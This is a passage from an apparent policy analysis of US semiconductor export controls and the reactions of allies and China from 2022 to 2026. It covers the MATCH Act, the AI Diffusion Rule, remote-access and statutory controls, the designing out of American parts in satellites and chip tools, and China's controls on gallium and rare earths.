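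The next day ten members of parliament submitted a motion asking the government to press the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and said he would raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. He also announced a direct appeal to Congress, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026). Sjoerdsma cut short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington.

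Talk of European countermeasures is much vaguer. *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技 that relays the Taiwanese outlet Digitimes, says some people in the Netherlands have called for protective measures at European level, but it names no particular measure. Sjoerdsma told parliament that the cabinet was working closely with Brussels and preparing in case the bill passed.

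A 1996 EU law forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions, and the EU could in theory extend it to the MATCH Act. ASML would then have to break either European or American law, much as John Brown did during the pipeline dispute. Losing its American parts would probably hurt ASML more than losing its Chinese customers, so extending the law would be a poor way to protect it.

### Two views of fairness

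The bill's American sponsors start from the gaps Wolf described. If an American toolmaker can't sell to a Chinese plant or repair its machines, but a Dutch or Japanese competitor can, the plant stays in business and the American company loses revenue. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* therefore presents the bill as a way both to keep the American lead in AI and to help American firms compete on equal terms. The Senate text also calls a diplomatic agreement, with incentives for allies, "the best and most sustainable path".

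The sponsors have a good case on backfill, because the Netherlands and Japan have had more than three years to close the gaps. The sponsors are also quite open about their commercial motive. The House text would bar officials from using the extension in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over allied ones. This gives allies some reason to question whether the deadline protects their security as well as America's.

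The Dutch government's first objection is about sovereignty. The foreign ministry told Politico that each country should set its own export rules and that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners". The government doesn't oppose all controls on sales to China, and has itself limited some of ASML's sales there since 2023.

ASML also has money at stake. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the bill puts up to $9 billion of the company's sales at risk, and JP Morgan has cut its forecast of ASML's 2028 revenue by 10 per cent because of it. These losses would be painful, but ASML could bear them more easily now than a few years ago. Demand for AI chips outside China has brought it record sales in 2026, and China will account for about a fifth of its revenue that year, down from nearly a third in 2025.

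ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese toolmakers develop faster. This is plausible, because a Chinese chipmaker that can't buy from ASML has to give its orders, and its engineers' advice, to a domestic supplier. But China has already made lithography a national priority, so it is unclear how much more effort another restriction would prompt. Jetten argues to the Americans that the United States depends on ASML and would not gain if the company lost market share.

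Japan has a similar commercial interest through Tokyo Electron, whose etching machines the bill would also cover. Japan's 2023 rules suggest it would share the Dutch objections. In those rules, Japan chose to judge applications one by one, without presuming refusal, and a mandatory policy of denial would take away that choice.

### Agreement or fear?

When the Dutch and Japanese governments imposed controls in 2023, they seem to have agreed with Washington that China should not have the best machines, but American pressure seems to have determined when they acted and how far they went. If they had shared Washington's view completely, they would probably have acted sooner and covered servicing and named companies as well. Fear alone, though, would not easily explain why they left such obvious gaps or why Washington accepted them.

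Fear has mattered more since then. South Korea faced the December 2024 rule before it had adopted equivalent controls, and the MATCH Act would put the Netherlands and Japan in the same position. Companies have had less choice than governments throughout, because they can't easily replace their American parts.

If the bill passes despite its objections, the Dutch government intends to ask Washington not to enforce it. In 1982 France and Britain ordered their companies to deliver the pipeline equipment despite US controls, but Dutch ministers have not suggested giving ASML a similar order.

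## How long the US chip rules have lasted, 2022 to 2026

Since January 2025, the United States has abandoned, reversed or suspended three chip measures, each in less than 150 days, the time the MATCH Act would give allies to match US controls.

| Measure | Began | What happened next | Time in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| First chip thresholds | October 2022 | Stricter thresholds replaced them in November 2023 | 13 months |
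| Revised thresholds | November 2023 | Still on the control list | 3 years so far |
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | The government abandoned it in May 2025 and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026 | Most of it never applied |
| Licence requirement for Nvidia's H20 chip | April 2025 | The government agreed in July 2025 to grant licences | 3 months as an effective ban |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Suspended since November 2025 | 6 weeks |
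| Case-by-case review for chips like the H200 | January 2026 | Still in force | 11 months so far |
| Draft rule on worldwide licensing | Never issued | The Commerce Department withdrew it in March 2026 | None |
| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | Still in force | 2 weeks so far |

Two presidents have kept the basic requirement, introduced in October 2022, that sellers get a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. The chips and buyers it covers have changed repeatedly, and so has officials' willingness to grant licences.

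### Chips designed to fit the rules

The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which computed as fast as its restricted A100 but had a slower data link. It later made a similar version of the newer H100, called the H800. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, so the slower link was a drawback, but the chips were still very useful.

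The 2023 revision dropped the data-link test and introduced the present thresholds for total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, so the A800 and H800 needed licences. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,400 was half the main limit. But the H20 could move data in and out of its memory faster than the H100 could, and that speed matters a great deal for running a trained model.

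In April 2025 the government told Nvidia by letter, without publishing a new rule, that it would need a licence for the H20 as well. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for chips and supplies it could no longer use. In July the government reversed its decision, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from the H20 sales.

The United States next eased its rules on the H200, which has a TPP of about 15,800, more than six times the H20's. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25 per cent of the proceeds. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) links the easing to Trump's meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping in South Korea that October. Trump called the 25 per cent payment a tariff, which matters because the US Constitution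 forbids taxes on exports. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing on their way to China, so the government can tax them as imports.

The January 2026 rule put the new policy into the regulations. Sellers must show that American customers have enough supply, and may send China no more than half the number of a given chip that they sell in the United States. Buyers must have security procedures to keep the chips from unauthorised users.

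A government could reasonably aim to keep China one generation behind instead of below a fixed level of performance. That aim would explain the January rule, since Nvidia's Blackwell chips had overtaken the H200 by then, but not why the much weaker H20 was considered too dangerous to sell nine months earlier. Taking a share of the money from China's purchases of advanced AI chips also makes the US policy harder to defend to allies such as the Netherlands, which restricts ASML's sales partly to stop China from making such chips.

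The H200 trade did not last long. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s to China and had told investors to expect no revenue there, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the previous quarter.

### Three tiers of countries

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before it left office. Earlier rules had mainly concerned China and a few dozen other countries. This one would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere and sorted the world into three groups:

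| Group | Examples | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 partners | Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan | No national limit |
| Most other countries | India, Israel, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland | A national limit, with exceptions for small orders and approved data centres |
| Countries under US arms embargoes, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Officials would presume refusal |

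The limit for a country in the middle group was a total TPP of 790 million through 2027. At 15,800 per chip, that is 50,000 chips of the H100 or H200 class, fewer than one large AI data centre can hold.

The AI Diffusion Rule put ten members of the European Union in the top group and 17 in the middle one, although the EU is a single market and most of the 17 are American allies in NATO. The European Commission objected the day Washington announced the rule, arguing that selling chips to the whole EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. Governments in the middle group had not agreed to their ranking and had no vote on it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also treats buyers differently, but it does so based on their safeguards and treaty commitments, which they can change. The AI Diffusion Rule had no published standard that a country could meet to join the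 top group.

In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the announcement came amid protests from industry and from partners and allies. It is hard to separate the influence of industry from that of partners and allies. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule, and the new administration preferred to bargain with countries one at a time. The same week, Trump toured the Gulf and announced chip deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had both been in the rule's middle group.

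The administration promised a replacement but has never issued a full one. In March 2026 it withdrew a draft that would again have required licences worldwide. The old rule stayed in the regulations for 18 months after the government stopped enforcing it. Morrison Foerster writes that companies could not be sure which parts still applied, because some parts only restated earlier official guidance.

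The bureau finally removed most of the rule in November 2026, including its controls on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. It kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, probably because its new control on remote access, described below, applies to data centres in any country.

### The affiliates rule did not return

The Affiliates Rule, which covers firms at least half owned by listed companies, was due to take effect again on 9 November 2026, after a one-year suspension that Washington agreed to in its trade truce with China.

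The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) kept the affiliates rule suspended until 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) presented this as part of the same truce. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China also extended its suspension of controls on 16 American organisations for two months from 10 November, citing the latest round of trade talks.

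The notice shows that one government can trade a control away quickly and without any other government's agreement. The bureau filed it on a Thursday afternoon and published it the following Monday. The bureau had collected public comments on the original Affiliates Rule but did not consider them before extending the suspension. It says it will consider them for future rules.

By contrast, the United States needed the consent of every other member to loosen the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rule for India in 2008. A consensus rule is hard to tighten or loosen, whereas a government can easily change its own rule in either direction. That makes a national rule useful in a negotiation with China but unreliable for anyone who has planned around it.

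The short extensions add to the problem because the Affiliates Rule will return automatically in January unless the bureau acts again. Until then, companies that sell to Chinese firms can legally ignore who owns those firms, but they would be unwise to stop checking. The suspension therefore gives companies less relief than a repeal would, and it leaves Washington with something to offer at the next round of talks.

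American politicians also worry about this kind of bargaining. Senate Democrats held a news conference to press Trump on AI export controls when he met Xi again in September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

### Closing a gap in four days

An advantage of easy revision is that the US can address gaps in its rules, as it did with the November 2026 rule on remote access. Export controls restrict shipments, but a Chinese company can use a chip without importing it by renting time on one in a data centre in another country. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, describes this as a loophole that the new rule closes.

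The bureau announced the rule on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides computing power above a threshold to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. The threshold is a total TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence.

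A supplier group could not have done this in four days. The 2023 revision was also fairly quick, closing the loophole for the A800 and H800 about a year after Nvidia found it. Being able to drop a rule quickly is also useful. If the AI Diffusion Rule was a mistake, as its critics in Europe and at Nvidia believed, abandoning it in four months was better than spending years seeking every partner's consent.

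But a government that can act quickly may still not do so. The bureau asked for public comments on remote access in October 2023, three years before it issued this rule. The Wassenaar Arrangement can take about that long to list a new item. The politics changed in November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. Even within one government, then, policy can depend on which department has the most influence.

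Making rules quickly also leaves the law less settled. The public can comment on the rule only after it has taken effect, and has until 19 January 2027 to do so. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also contains "contestable" claims about whether some earlier data-centre arrangements with Chinese customers were legal. A company that followed the rules as it understood them in 2025 may now find that the government interprets them differently.

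Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend despite the reversals, with controls growing "in fits and starts" since October 2022. This accurately describes the number of rules and the kinds of business they cover. It is less accurate for the chips themselves, since Washington was willing to license a much more powerful chip for China in 2026 than in 2023.

### The AI Overwatch Act

Congress can limit these reversals by putting a control into a statute, which the president can't suspend unless the statute allows it. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored in the Senate by the Republican Jim Banks, would do this for the most powerful chips. Faisal describes its main provisions:

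- a ban of at least 18 months on selling chips of the Blackwell class to China and other countries of concern;
- a 30-day period in which Congress could block licences for other advanced chips;
- limits on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres.

In 2025 Congress left a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of that year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House. In July 2026 Senator Banks got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the next defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Beijing denounced the act and its two companion bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

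Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, the day its chair, Tim Scott, cleared the way for all three bills to join the final defence bill. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and asked why the company now supported this one. The Act is not yet law and, like the MATCH Act, depends on the defence bill.

The ban would restrict the president much more than the 30-day review would. Since a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress has been able to overturn an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. Blocking a chip licence would therefore usually take a two-thirds vote in both houses, as blocking a nuclear cooperation agreement has since 1985. The review would still delay sales and force officials to defend them in public.

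Even the ban may be brief. If it starts this month, its guaranteed 18 months end in June 2028, about seven months before Trump leaves office. He could then offer China Blackwell chips in another trade deal, although the chips would be several years old.

A statute that only stops officials from loosening the chip rules is less open to the usual objection to fixing controls in law, that the technology changes faster than Congress does. Nvidia needed only about a month to sell a chip that fitted the 2022 thresholds, and a new law could take years. But if Nvidia designed a chip just below the statutory limit, the bureau could presumably still restrict it under its existing powers, as it did with the H20.

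## Designing out American content, from satellites to chips

Changes in the chip rules make American parts riskier for foreign toolmakers, because a machine they can sell freely today may need a US licence next year. Toolmakers can respond by building the machine without those parts, which the trade calls designing out. European satellite makers tried this in the 2000s, and critics of extraterritorial controls have cited the case ever since.

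Whether designing out American parts is profitable depends on how many sales it makes possible. Suppose, for illustration, that a satellite earns its maker a $15 million profit but contains a $100,000 American part that US law bars from a certain country. Using a $1 million European substitute reduces the profit to $14.1 million but makes the sale possible. If redesigning and retesting the satellite costs $40 million, the maker recovers the money on its third sale to that country. A market too small for three sales wouldn't justify the expense.

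The substitute can also remain available after the dispute ends. Once a European supplier has developed it, other customers can buy it, including those the American control was never meant to affect.

### Satellites without listed parts

In 1996 the US government moved commercial satellites from the State Department's arms-trade rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), to the Commerce Department's looser dual-use rules. Around the same time, a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite failed. An insurer wanted an explanation before covering more launches, and the American firms Loral and Hughes took part in the review. The government later fined both firms heavily, amid concern that their advice had helped China's missile programme. *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (Hoffner 2020) reports that Congress ordered satellites back under ITAR in 1998 and that the change took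 effect in 1999.

ITAR has no equivalent of the de minimis thresholds. According to *ITAR Reform*, by the law firm Milbank, any foreign product that contains an ITAR-controlled item is also subject to ITAR. A French satellite with one listed American circuit therefore needed State Department approval to be shipped to a launch site, and the department would not approve shipment to China.

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002, and a Chinese rocket launched the first in April 2005. Alcatel Space's successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line. According to SpaceNews, the buyers were Chinese operators and others who wanted to use China's cheap Long March rockets.

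European governments helped replace American parts. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) describes a European Space Agency study of ITAR that led to a new version of a star tracker, a sensor that determines which way a satellite is pointing. The new version replaced the American components and used French ones for error correction.

American satellite builders also lost customers who had no interest in China. In 2003, Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European maker Astrium instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery, according to The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry*. Telesat Canada also chose Astrium. Most European makers apart from Thales still relied on American components, so these customers were probably avoiding American paperwork more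 than the components themselves.

### The investigation of Thales

The State Department doubted that the "ITAR-free" satellites were free of controlled parts and began investigating in 2008. Thales Alenia Space gave the department an account of the controlled parts it had bought. The department then asked for detailed designs and a list of every component, whatever its origin. Thales refused, saying that the data were proprietary and that French law barred it from sharing them.

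Between 2001 and 2003, Aeroflex, a New York company, shipped 100 custom circuits to France for the Spacebus 4000, the satellite model that Thales sold as ITAR-free. Aeroflex had treated the circuits as dual-use goods, but they were on the US arms list, and they were later launched into orbit from China. Aeroflex voluntarily disclosed nearly all its violations and agreed in July 2013 to an $8 million penalty, half of it suspended, SpaceNews reported.

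Thales Alenia Space gave up the label that August and lost its product line, but it paid no fine. It said several American suppliers had misclassified their parts since about 2000, and that the State Department had found the suppliers, not Thales, at fault (SpaceNews published the full statement).

An "ITAR-free" product could still contain American parts. Thales had avoided parts on the arms list but bought others that their makers described as commercial, so whether its product was ITAR-free depended on how American firms and officials classified each circuit. To avoid that risk, a maker would have had to remove all American parts, which is much harder.

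In the defence act for fiscal year 2013, Congress allowed most commercial satellites to return to Commerce Department control, and the change took effect in November 2014. Wolf, the Commerce official in charge, said in a presentation that listed parts built into such a satellite would no longer bring the whole satellite under ITAR. European makers could then use American parts much more easily in satellites for most of the world. The ban on sending any American content to China remained because Congress had made it a condition of the reform.

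### How much market share did the rules cost?

Advocates of reform often said that the American share of world satellite manufacturing had fallen from 63 per cent in 1998 to 41 per cent in 2005. Both figures are based on revenue reports by the Satellite Industry Association, a trade body. The 63 per cent is the Air Force Research Laboratory's average for 1996 to 1998. Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) gives the 41 per cent as the association's figure for 2005 alone, the weakest year for world sales in the series. Using that single year makes little difference, since the laboratory's average for 2002 to 2006 is 42 per cent.

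The size of the fall depends heavily on the measure used. The association's revenue figures include government satellites, and ITAR was unlikely to drive the US government's own orders abroad. The table compares these figures with other counts. The order figures come from Flight International, and the steepest fall comes from *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, an appeal for looser rules by the AIA, an aerospace lobby.

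| American share of | Before the 1999 change | After | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing revenue, including government satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) | 21 |
| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) | 19 |
| The same, in geostationary orbit only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) | 10 |
| New orders for communications satellites | 75% (ten-year average) | 45% (2000) | 30 |
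| Commercial satellites, according to AIA | 73% | 27% | 46 |

The geostationary count is probably the fairest, because all the main makers compete to build these large, expensive satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. The broader count of launches includes the many small, mostly American-built satellites of the Iridium and Globalstar constellations of the late 1990s. Both companies then went bankrupt in the telecommunications slump, and American builders would have lost that business under any export rules.

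Six points of the ten-point fall in geostationary share had already occurred in launches between 1999 and 2001. A satellite usually takes two or three years to build, so customers had ordered many of these satellites before the rules changed. This suggests that ITAR caused less than half of the 21-point fall in revenue share, although revenue share is based on dollars and geostationary share on the number of satellites.

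Hoffner goes further and calls the ITAR-free threat largely a myth. The industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, so Alcatel's ITAR-free model added nothing to these statistics until 2005, after most of the decline. The American share also recovered to 69 per cent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. However, the 2013 figure again includes government satellites, so it doesn't show that foreign customers came back.

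New orders are the best evidence against him, since they respond to a rule immediately. In 2000 American makers won 13 orders and European ones 16. At their old average share, the Americans would have won about 22 of the 29. But one year with so few orders proves little, and the figures come from the same trade association, which was blaming export controls for the losses.

European makers had other advantages. France partly owned Alcatel, and American space companies surveyed by the Air Force laboratory wrote in "Buy European" protectionism more often than any other competitive factor. They also reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales to ITAR between 2003 and 2006, about 17 per cent of what they sold abroad. The State Department refused fewer than 1 per cent of licence applications in those years, and the companies blamed most of the losses on slow processing. Manufacturers did design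 out American content, but only to a limited extent, and licensing delays seem to have cost American firms more in lost sales.

### Why chip tools are harder to free from US law

Removing American parts could be enough to free a satellite from US export controls, but the foreign direct product rule also covers products made with American technology or equipment. A Japanese company could replace every American valve and circuit board in its machines and still need a US licence to ship some of them to China from a factory in Malaysia.

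The exemptions for allies also reduce the incentive to design out American content. A company that ships from Japan would gain little by removing its American parts if they are already below the 25 per cent threshold. But the MATCH Act would let the US government cut off essential parts, so a cautious toolmaker might start looking for substitutes now.

Tokyo Electron would have far more to gain from designing out American content than Alcatel did. China provided more than 40 per cent of its revenue in fiscal 2025, according to KrASIA's *China snaps up US chip tools via Southeast Asia*. CSET's *Preserving the Chokepoints* expects the foreign direct product rule to work in the short run but to encourage designing out in the long run.

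There is little direct evidence that foreign chip toolmakers have begun designing out American parts. Reinsch (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls*, cites one person in the industry who said that a Japanese toolmaker was removing American parts and advertising its machines as outside US jurisdiction, and who thought the practice was widespread. The report names neither the company nor the parts, and it appeared just before the December 2024 rule made removing them less useful. Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, two American toolmakers that would benefit from looser controls, funded the work.

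Two more recent accounts describe backfill, in which allied suppliers replace American ones, as when France took over the fuel supply at Tarapur. Neither shows an allied company redesigning its own machine to remove American content. McGuire told Congress in November 2025 that weaker allied controls were shifting market share away from American toolmakers. In April 2026 Kevin Kurland, a former Commerce Department official, told Nikkei Asia that Europe and Japan could supply many of the parts that blacklisted Chinese toolmakers can't buy from the United States.

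### Chinese plants replace American tools

The evidence is much better for Chinese buyers. Yangtze Memory (YMTC), a leading Chinese memory chipmaker, began a campaign in 2019 to remove American technology from its supply chain. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers worked on this full-time, although no significant US control applied to the company then. Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American suppliers the year before, and YMTC feared it might be next. An investor in YMTC later told the Financial Times that the company bought Chinese equipment if it worked, then equipment from any country except the United States, and otherwise developed what it needed jointly with a supplier.

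The Chinese government now also pushes chipmakers to replace foreign equipment. Those that want approval for new capacity must show that at least half their equipment will be Chinese, according to Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025), which relied on three unnamed sources because Beijing has not published the rule. Officials relax it for advanced production lines, where Chinese tools are not yet good enough. Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, has also learned to make replacement wafer holders for machines from the American company Lam Research, which could no longer service them.

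Estimates of the share of chipmaking tools that China buys from domestic firms vary widely. For 2023, they include 9.6, 15 and 40 per cent. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* gives 25 per cent for 2024 and 35 per cent for 2025. The 40 per cent estimate for 2023 is probably too high or measures something else, since it would imply that the share fell while Chinese toolmakers were reporting record sales. Domestic firms now supply about 40 per cent of China's etching and thin-film deposition tools.

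A rise in Chinese toolmakers' share of their home market from 25 to 35 per cent cuts the foreign share from 75 to 65 per cent. Foreign toolmakers' sales would still hold steady if the market grew by about 15 per cent, which helps to explain why they have complained of losing the Chinese market while earning so much there.

Customs data can also be misleading. China's direct imports of American chipmaking equipment fell by more than 34 per cent in 2025, to about $2 billion, the lowest since 2017. But Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, the three largest American toolmakers, took in nearly $19 billion from China in fiscal 2025. They ship many of their machines from Singapore and Malaysia, so these appear in customs data as Southeast Asian imports.

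American design software has been harder to replace. A companion study by Reinsch, published in October 2025, found that the United States still dominated the market for the programs engineers use to lay out chips, though its share was slowly declining. The study rated designing out as a smaller threat than workforce problems and weak enforcement. An association of design-software companies, which had little reason to want the threat played down, helped pay for the study.

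The research firm TrendForce projects that domestic products will take 50 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2026. Much of this is a direct result of US law, which bars Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese firms. Beijing's response to the H200 is better evidence of Chinese preferences. Washington allowed the chip's sale, but the Chinese government urged companies to avoid American chips "unless absolutely necessary" and was reportedly planning to cap imports of advanced ones.

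### Did the controls cause the switch?

China wanted its own chipmaking equipment long before 2022. A 2015 government plan called for Chinese firms to supply 30 per cent of the tools for one class of fairly advanced chips by 2025, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. China also came to dominate solar-cell equipment, which was never under US export controls. The *True Impact* paper reports that research spending at Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021.

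Chinese chipmakers had for years resisted their government's wish that they buy domestic tools, because foreign tools were better. A former Naura employee told Reuters that Chinese plants gave domestic suppliers a real chance only once the US restrictions left them no choice. China already had the subsidies and the ambition to build its own tools, and the controls seem to have brought in the customers. The controls also deprived Chinese toolmakers of American parts and advice, so their net effect on the quality of Chinese tools is unclear.

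### What would show that designing out is large

Orders at American component makers would be the best evidence of whether allied companies are designing out American parts. If those orders fell while Japanese and Dutch toolmakers were building more machines, the loss would be serious, because the toolmakers would be using substitutes in machines for every customer. If they used substitutes only in models for China, the damage would be mostly confined to a market that Washington is already restricting.

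Chinese plants that make older kinds of chips can still legally buy many American tools, so their purchases can show whether Chinese buyers are avoiding US law. If American companies lose sales there while Japanese and Dutch companies keep theirs, buyers are avoiding US law, and looser rules might win some of them back. If all foreign suppliers lose sales, the cause is more likely China's drive for self-sufficiency, and looser American rules would recover little.

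The figures so far point more to the drive for self-sufficiency. The 50 per cent rule hurts Japanese, South Korean and European suppliers as well as American ones, and each of the three big American toolmakers still earned more than 30 per cent of its sales in China in fiscal 2025. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* calls the industry's claims of harm "far overblown". However, stockpiling may have hidden some of the loss, because Chinese plants have bought foreign machines early for fear of further controls. The effect should be clearer once they have installed those machines and need to order more.

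## China's controls on gallium, germanium and rare earths

China has responded to the US chip rules by building its own tools and imposing its own export controls. In October 2025 it claimed control over foreign-made magnets containing as little as 0.1 per cent Chinese rare earths by value. US companies now faced the kind of rule that the United States had applied to foreign goods for decades.

### What China supplies

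The gallium figure below comes from *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), a summary for the US Geological Survey (USGS). The germanium figure comes from *Lessons from China's Weaponisation of Critical Minerals* (Kumar and Kotasthane, 2026), and the rare-earth figure from *China suspends ban on exports to US* (Australian Mining Review, 2025).

| Material | China's share of world output | Main uses |
|---|---|---|
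| Gallium | 99% of unrefined metal | Chips for radar, telecoms and fast computers; lasers and LEDs |
| Germanium | About 60% | Fibre-optic cable, infrared lenses, some chips, solar cells |
| Rare earths, a group of 17 metals | Over 90% of processed metals and of magnets | Motors in electric cars, wind turbines, missiles |

Chipmaking tools also need rare earths. Lithography machines use strong rare-earth magnets in the motors that move silicon wafers into position. Other tools deposit thin films on the wafer by knocking atoms off a block of material called a sputtering target, and some targets contain rare earths.

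China's position depends more on processing than on reserves. USGS's *Production of Mineral Commodities and Geospatial Map of the Mineral Industries* (2026) found that China's shares of world reserves were much smaller than its shares of production. Gallium, for example, occurs in tiny amounts in bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and refiners can recover it wherever they process the ore. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all produced gallium until they stopped between 2013 and 2016. Other countries could therefore produce it again, though this would take years.

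### Licences in 2023, a ban in 2024

In July 2023 China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. The Dutch government had issued its rules on chipmaking machines days earlier, and Japan's took effect the same month. Chinese exporters had to show that each shipment had a committed buyer, which made it hard for traders abroad to rebuild their stocks. According to USGS's *Gallium* (2025), the price of unrefined gallium inside China rose from $240 a kilogram in June 2023 to $420 in October 2024.

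On 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced a large package of chip controls, China banned the export of all dual-use goods to American military users. It also said it would in principle block exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, such as industrial diamonds, to any buyer in the United States.

The ministry also announced that anyone, in any country, who passed banned Chinese-origin goods on to an American buyer would be legally liable. This rule resembled the re-export licences that the United States had long required for American goods. The ministry did not yet claim control over goods made in other countries.

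### Prices rose, but Americans kept using gallium

Schnebele's figures for the United States show how little the ban reduced consumption:

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price of imported gallium metal, per kg | $432 | $365 | $439 | $580 |
| Imports of gallium metal, kg | 11,400 | 11,400 | 11,000 | 25,000 |
| Imports of gallium arsenide wafers, kg | 424,000 | 163,000 | 152,000 | 110,000 |
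| Consumption of gallium, kg | 19,700 | 17,800 | 18,700 | 19,000 |

Gallium consumption was slightly higher in 2025, when the ban was in force for most of the year, than in 2024. The price of imported metal rose by about a third. That increase adds roughly $3.5 million to the cost of 25,000 kilograms, which is very little for an industry that makes radar and telecoms chips. Retail prices abroad for high-purity gallium rose by over 200 per cent, but large manufacturers rarely buy at retail.

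Before the ban, the USGS had estimated that a complete halt in Chinese gallium and germanium exports could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, but the actual halt was far from complete. Kumar and Kotasthane conclude that China failed to gain lasting leverage because American buyers turned to suppliers in Japan, Germany and Canada, and American firms made more of their own wafers.

Those suppliers were probably not independent of China. Japan and Russia, the only remaining producers of unrefined gallium outside China, together made about 9,000 kilograms in 2025, while the United States imported 25,000 kilograms of gallium metal. Recycled scrap and old stocks must have supplied some of the difference, and some metal may have come directly from China after it suspended the ban that November. But much of the rest was probably produced in China and then refined elsewhere. If so, the resale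 clause had little effect, and the US could be more vulnerable if China cut off the refiners too.

The ban can't have directly caused most of the sharp fall in wafer imports. China supplied less than 5 per cent of those wafers in the two and a half years before the licences began, and most of the fall came in 2023. China's share briefly jumped to 79 per cent in November 2024, a month before the ban. American buyers may have been stocking up, much as Chinese chipmakers did before the Dutch and Japanese tool controls.

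The evidence on germanium is weaker because the USGS doesn't publish yearly consumption. Imports of germanium metal fell by two thirds in 2025, after two years of unusually large purchases, but imports of germanium dioxide were the highest since 2021.

The restrictions also encouraged competitors. Companies have announced gallium projects in Australia, Canada, Greece, Kazakhstan and South Korea, and the US government gave one company $29.9 million towards a plant in Louisiana that will recover gallium from industrial waste. These projects will need gallium prices to stay fairly high. China could undercut them by selling freely again, since it can produce 1.6 million kilograms a year and used just over half of that capacity in 2025.

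### Rare earths bring quicker results

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China began to require export licences for seven rare earths and related products, including some magnets. The seven include dysprosium and terbium, which help magnets keep their strength when hot. The requirement applied to exports to every country, so European and Japanese carmakers had to wait for licences too.

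Shortages appeared within weeks. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May because it ran short of magnets. In July the United States dropped new licence requirements on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing magnets for American firms.

The gallium ban had brought no such concession in its first seven months. The difference probably comes from how much of each material industry uses and how quickly factories run out. The United States bought only about $15 million worth of gallium metal in 2025, and a small stock can last a chip company a long time. Carmakers, by contrast, use many magnets and keep few spares, and a missing part worth a few dollars can stop an assembly line.

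### The 0.1 per cent rule

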